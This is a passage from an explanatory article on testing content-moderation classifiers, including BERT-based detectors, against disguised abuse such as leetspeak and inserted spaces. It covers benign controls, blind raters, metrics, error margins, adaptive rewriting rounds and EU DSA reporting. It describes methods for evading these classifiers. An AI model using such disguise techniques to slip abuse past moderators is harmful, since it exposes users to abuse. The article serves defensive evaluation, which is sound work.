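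Testers also need to search the training data for their seeds. Górski and colleagues found 899 of the 900 texts in PL-Guard, a Polish safety benchmark, in the data they had used to train Baszta, so they excluded PL-Guard from their results. A search for exact matches misses copies with small changes, so normalising both sets of texts before comparing them is safer.

### Edits that someone else can repeat

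Each edit should be a small program with a written rule, a strength setting and a fixed random seed, which is a number that makes the program repeat the same random choices and is unrelated to the seed texts. Without a fixed random seed, two releases of a detector would be scored on different tests, and a change in the score might come from luck. One set of random choices can also be unusually easy or hard, so each edit should be run with several fixed random seeds.

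A test suite can measure the strength of a disguise by the share of characters changed, as in VIPER, or by the number of words changed. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* counts how many types of edit are applied to a sentence, from two at the easiest level to four at the hardest. A suite needs at least one light and one heavy setting, since evasion may level off well before the heaviest disguise.

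The rule must also state which words the program edits, since picking them at random makes a detector look better than it is. The test suite can include spellings collected from real users as a separate kind of edit, with a record of where each came from.

### Harmless texts with the same edits

The suite must also apply every edit, at the same strength, to benign controls. Two types are useful because they reveal different mistakes. "I felt like an 1d10t when I missed the bus" contains a disguised insult, but the writer aims it at themselves, so it exposes a detector that has learned "1d10t" as a new bad word. "My n3ighbour fixed the fence" contains nothing rude, so it exposes a detector that treats odd spelling as abuse.

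The suite also needs ordinary, unedited harmless posts, because a repair step or a retrained model can raise false alarms on those too. A test without harmless texts can mislead badly. Górski and colleagues first set the Baszta classifier's thresholds on a benchmark with almost no harmless texts, and the classifier then flagged every harmless text as crime. Resetting the thresholds on a balanced collection fixed this, but the classifier then caught less of the harmful text in the original benchmark.

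### Readers who haven't seen the original

People have to check whether an insult is still readable after a program edits it, because this can't be checked automatically. They should not see the original first, because anyone who has just read "idiot" will recognise it in almost any disguise. In *On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, raters saw the original and edited tweets side by side and judged whether the meaning had survived. That is a reasonable way to find changes of meaning, but it probably overestimates how many people would understand the edited tweet on its own.

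A reader who has seen a different disguise of the same sentence isn't a fresh reader either. If each seed has a plain version and four edited ones, the tester can divide the readers into five groups and give each group only one version of every seed. Each reader then answers three questions:

1. How easy is the text to read?
2. What does the altered word say in normal spelling?
3. Does the text break the site's policy?

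The plain versions provide a baseline. If readers consider 95% of the plain seeds offensive and 92% of the leetspeak ones, the edit accounts for only three percentage points of the disagreement.

Röttger and colleagues let HateCheck's annotators mark sentences as unrealistic, and no sentence was marked by more than one person. The real posts in *EvoHarmBench* have no undisguised original. Jian and colleagues had two moderation experts label each post independently and a third check the result. The experts also wrote down what each post meant and how its writer had disguised it. A site can use the same method for new disguises its moderators find.

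The tester then removes offensive texts that readers can't understand or no longer find offensive, and harmless ones that an edit has accidentally made rude. The tester has to do this before anyone runs the detector, or they will be tempted to remove the cases it got wrong. They should also report how many texts they removed for each edit, because an edit that makes 40% of insults unreadable is much less useful to an abuser than its success on the remaining 60% suggests.

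Removing a single version leaves that seed with fewer edits than the others, which lowers its chance of ever getting past the detector. The simplest solution is to exclude the whole seed from any score that combines several edits. Röttger and colleagues did something similar when they dropped every sentence made from a faulty template to keep the target groups balanced.

### Edits the detector has never seen

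The training data should exclude some kinds of edit entirely, as well as every version of the test seeds. If the detector trains on a leetspeak version of a sentence and the test contains the same sentence with added spaces, the detector may recognise the sentence without decoding the disguise.

Holding out only the heavier strengths of a disguise is a weaker test. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, HateBERT did best across the difficulty levels when trained on all of them, and second best when trained on the easiest level alone. Training on light disguises therefore seems to help with heavier ones of the same kinds, so a good score on heavy leetspeak is little evidence of how a detector trained on light leetspeak would handle sound-alikes.

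### Testing everything between the user and the decision

A detector's score when tested outside the site's software can differ from its performance for users. The text box may strip invisible characters, a language filter may send a post to the wrong model, and a cleaning step may undo the disguise or damage the text further. In the tests by Rusert and his co-authors, one BERT detector received text with emoji already converted into English phrases and hashtags split into words, so testing the BERT model alone would have given it different input.

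The tester should submit texts by the same route as a user's post and record the final action at the site's real threshold. Running both the plain and the edited texts with normalisation on and off gives four sets of results. The results without normalisation show how well the detector works on its own, while those with it show what an abuser would face. The difference between the two settings on plain harmless posts measures the harm that normalisation does to honest users.

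The people who write the edits shouldn't also write the repair rules, since a shared table of substitutions would make the repair look nearly perfect.

### Four scores

These four scores cover most of what an operator needs to know:

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Recall on edited text | Edited offensive texts caught ÷ all edited offensive texts |
| Failure rate | Seeds caught unedited but missed after the edit ÷ seeds caught unedited |
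| Worst-case failure rate | Seeds caught unedited but missed after at least one edit ÷ seeds caught unedited |
| Change in false alarms | (Controls flagged after the edit − controls flagged before it) ÷ all controls |

The failure rate leaves out seeds that the detector missed before the edit, so it can make a bad detector look good. A detector that catches only 10 of 200 plain insults, and still catches all 10 after the edit, has a failure rate of zero. The results should therefore always include recall alongside the failure rate.

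The worst-case score counts the most damaging edit for each text, as Goodfellow advises. Adding edits can raise the score but never lower it, so testers should report it with the number of edits. Harmless posts don't need a worst-case score, because ordinary users don't try several disguises to get flagged.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical suite of 200 offensive seeds and 200 benign controls, the detector catches 180 of the seeds in plain spelling. When the seeds are written in leetspeak, it misses 54 of those 180, as well as the 20 it missed before.

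| | Unedited | Leetspeak |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive texts caught, of 200 | 180 | 126 |
| Controls flagged, of 200 | 10 | 24 |
| Recall | 90% | 63% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 12% |
| Macro F1 | 0.925 | 0.751 |

The failure rate is 54 ÷ 180, or 30%. Another 180 seeds would give a slightly different answer, so the result needs a margin of error. The Wilson interval is a standard choice because it behaves sensibly with small samples and with rates near 0 or 100%. For an observed rate *p* among *n* seeds, its limits are

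(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 180, it runs from about 24% to 37%. The formula treats the seeds as a random sample of the insults that the site receives. If the tester wrote them at a desk, the true uncertainty is larger, and no formula can supply the difference.

The detector falsely flags 14 more controls, a rise of 7 percentage points. Since the same controls appear in both columns, the margin of error depends on how many changed in each direction. If the detector newly flags 16 and stops flagging 2, a simple 95% interval for the rise is about 3 to 11 points. So leetspeak almost certainly causes some false alarms here, though their number is uncertain.

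### Adding another edit

Suppose the tester also disguises the same 180 seeds by inserting spaces. In this example, also invented, the detector misses 36 of them, or 20%, including 18 that it also missed in leetspeak. The number of seeds with at least one successful disguise is 54 + 36 − 18 = 72, so the worst-case failure rate is 40%, with a Wilson interval of about 33% to 47%. The average of the two failure rates is 25%.

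Both versions of a seed share the same surrounding words, so a sentence with only one clue to its offensiveness is likely to fail under both edits. The two edits therefore don't provide 360 independent tests. If the failures were independent, about 11 seeds would fail under both edits (180 × 0.3 × 0.2), but 18 do in the example.

The usual correction divides the number of results by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of edits per seed and *r* is the correlation between their results. Here *r* is about 0.2, so 360 results are about as informative as 300 independent ones. The correction grows with the number of edits, so with ten edits per seed and the same correlation, 1,800 results would be only as informative as about 640 independent ones. Beyond a certain point, only new seeds make the estimate much more precise, even though a program can produce thousands of disguised sentences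 in seconds.

Instead of using the formula, a tester can resample the seeds repeatedly, keeping each seed together with all its edits, and recalculate the score each time. The spread of those scores gives the margin of error.

### How macro F1 hides the loss

In the leetspeak example, macro F1 falls by 0.17 while recall falls by 0.27. The gap between the two drops gets much larger when disguised texts are a small part of the test. Suppose the test has 2,000 offensive and 2,000 harmless texts, a tenth of each group is in leetspeak, and the detector performs as before. Macro F1 falls from 0.925 to 0.908. Few people would hold back a release over a drop of 0.017, yet the detector misses 37% of the disguised offensive texts, compared with 10% of the plain ones.

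Macro F1 also doesn't show whether a detector's errors are mostly missed abuse or false alarms. On the leetspeak texts, the detector missed 74 offensive texts and flagged 24 harmless ones. Because the two classes are the same size, a detector that missed 24 and flagged 74 would have the same macro F1, but a site would need to respond to the two detectors in opposite ways.

Other averages can be worse. Górski and colleagues calculated that a program that only flagged every text as crime would have a micro F1 of 0.910 on their Polish benchmark, because micro F1 pools all the decisions into one score and 97% of the texts concerned crime. Macro F1, which averages the categories equally, would give that program a low score, but it also gave a fifth of the weight to vulgarity, which had only four positive examples in the test.

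### Deciding whether to release

An operator should set the limits before seeing the results. If the upper end of the interval for each edit's failure rate must be below 35%, the detector in the example fails, because its interval reaches 37% even though its measured rate is 30%. With 720 caught seeds and the same rate, the interval would be 27% to 33% and the detector would pass. This rule gives operators a reason to collect more seeds. Under a rule based on the measured rate alone, a detector could more easily pass a small test by luck.

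Some slices will be too small to support any decision. If the detector catches ten seeds and still catches all of them after an edit, the 95% interval for the miss rate extends up to 28%. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting such cases as "uninformative", separately from those where a check found no problem, and setting the boundary between the two in advance.

Large suites, by contrast, are prone to false alarms. Five edits, four policy categories and five languages make 100 slices. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if each of 100 independent checks has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, there will be at least one false alarm 92% of the time. When one slice out of 100 looks worse, it makes sense to retest it with new seeds before blocking the release.

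Checking the limit on false alarms takes the most data. If a new repair step causes no extra false alarms on 200 ordinary posts, the true rate of extra false alarms could still be about 1.5%, or 1,500 wrongly flagged posts per 100,000 harmless ones. Disguised insults are comparatively rare on most sites, so this many false alarms could easily outweigh everything the repair step catches. Harmless posts are easy to collect, so there is little reason not to use many thousands.

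Each release should also pass a regression test, which reruns cases that an earlier version handled correctly, because total scores don't show whether the new version fails on those cases. If it catches 20 insults the old one missed and misses 20 the old one caught, recall stays the same, but users will notice that an insult the site blocked last month now gets through.

Comparisons between versions also have to be fair. Baszta at first seemed to beat a rival Polish classifier on macro F1, but only Baszta had thresholds tuned for the test. When Górski and colleagues tuned both, that lead disappeared. They had also chosen their best model by its results on the same benchmark, which tends to overstate the winner's performance. Setting aside part of the suite that nobody uses to choose models or thresholds avoids this.

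### Keeping the suite up to date

Disguises change, so the suite needs new cases every few months. Moderators can supply offensive cases from user reports they have confirmed, and successful appeals can supply harmless ones. Agarwal and colleagues cite European Commission figures showing that users contested about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' complaint systems in two years, and that platforms overturned roughly 30% of them. A platform may restore a post even if removing it was not a mistake, so cases from appeals need the same label check as the rest. Someone should also remove names and other personal details, as Jian and colleagues did.

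Cases from reports shouldn't count towards the main scores. They are in the collection because the current detector missed them, so almost any other detector will look better on them, even one that is worse overall. They belong in the regression test, which only checks whether known failures have come back. New seeds for the main scores should come from a random sample of posts, with the edits applied afterwards.

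When part of the suite changes, testers need to run the old detector on the new version as well. Otherwise a drop from 70% to 60% might only mean that the test got harder.

### A separate adaptive round

In an adaptive round, a person or program revises disguises in response to the detector's decisions. A fixed suite can't imitate this process. Every detector has to be tested under the same conditions, including the starting texts, the number of attempts and the rewriting model. In *EvoHarmBench*, for example, Jian and colleagues used one rewriting model throughout their main comparison. A rewrite should count as a success only if blind readers still find it offensive.

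The best way to report the result is a curve showing the share of seeds that have evaded the detector after one attempt, five, twenty and so on. A site that blocks an account after five failed posts can then read off its own figure. This round needs to be reported separately, because adding its successes to the fixed suite would tailor the suite to one detector's weaknesses.

### Who gets to see the successful cases

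A list of insults that get past a working detector is useful to abusers. *On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* acknowledges that bad actors could use its attack, but releases the code and data to encourage better defences. Jian and colleagues say they will also release their full benchmark. Górski and colleagues are more cautious with the harmful prompts they generated for training, which they keep in access-controlled storage and ask others to treat as sensitive data.

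Publishing the test cases lets other researchers check the results, as several have done with published tests of Perspective. But public cases also end up in training data, and they may work on a live site until its operator fixes the detector. A reasonable compromise is to publish the number of cases, all the scores and a general description of the edit rules, while restricting access to the texts that evaded the detector and logging who opens them. The detector's supplier should get those texts privately. If the supplier trains on them, the operator has to move them out of the main test.

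### What EU law asks platforms to report

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires companies to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must break these down by official EU language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) set a common template, which applied from July 2025. Companies use it to report accuracy, precision and recall for each moderation system, such as a classifier, and to describe how they calculated them.

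The first reports in this format cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the overall figures that eight platforms gave:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100.0% | 96.0% | 52.0% |
| Instagram | 100.0% | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| LinkedIn | 99.0% | 98.0% | 87.0% |
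| Pinterest | 92.0% | 96.0% | 93.0% |
| Snapchat | 84.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, adverts | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

YouTube's figures for user content show that accuracy can be a misleading measure. If all three figures come from the same sample, about 1.1% of the items broke the rules and the system missed nearly all of them, so it was only as accurate as a system that flagged nothing.

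Snapchat's reported precision (94%), recall (95%) and accuracy (84%) can't all come from the same set of decisions, because that precision and recall would make accuracy at least about 89.6%. The figures may be averages over different systems or countries. Either way, the table can't be used to rank the platforms.

The language breakdown is incomplete as well. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of a post. A platform that doesn't track language would also struggle to build a test suite by language.

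Part of the problem is that the rules don't specify which data companies should use to calculate accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, point out that a company could have people review a random sample, or could count every decision not overturned on appeal as correct. Under the second method, a company can raise its reported accuracy by granting fewer appeals. The template also asks for recall "for automatically removed content", but nobody can calculate recall from removed posts alone, because it depends on the violations that stayed up.

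Agarwal and colleagues propose using a platform's own records to test its claims. Confirmed reports of posts the system left up give a minimum number of misses, and so a maximum for recall. In their invented example, a system removes a million posts, and moderators later confirm 140,000 violations it missed. Even if every removal was correct, recall can't be above 1,000,000 ÷ 1,140,000, or 87.7%. Successful appeals set a similar limit on precision. If a company reverses 47,000 of a million removals, it has missed a 3% target for wrongful removals, unless more than 36% of those reversals were mistakes.

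A system with few or no user reports doesn't necessarily work well, because users may not bother to report. The recall limit is valid only if the removal count covers such posts removed by every method the platform uses. The paper contains no real platform data, so it is unclear how often these limits would contradict a published figure. At present there is often no such figure, because the DSA doesn't require companies to set a target in advance.

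In principle, the same arithmetic could give an upper limit for recall on disguised abuse. Moderators would have to mark which confirmed reports involved a disguise, and someone would have to count the disguised posts among the automatic removals. The counting is harder because many of those posts are removed without anyone reading them.

The template has no accuracy field specifically for disguised text, and a weakness there would barely lower overall recall. If 5% of a site's offensive posts were in leetspeak and the detector performed as in the invented example, overall recall would be 88.7% instead of 90%. But companies can use the template to describe how their error rates vary between groups of content or people and to add explanatory notes, so a platform could report results from an evasion suite without any change in the law.

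On December 2, 2026, large platforms and national regulators met to discuss problems with the reports, including inconsistent data, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*. Participants said they were willing to cooperate on publishing the most accurate data possible, but the Commission's account mentions no new requirements.
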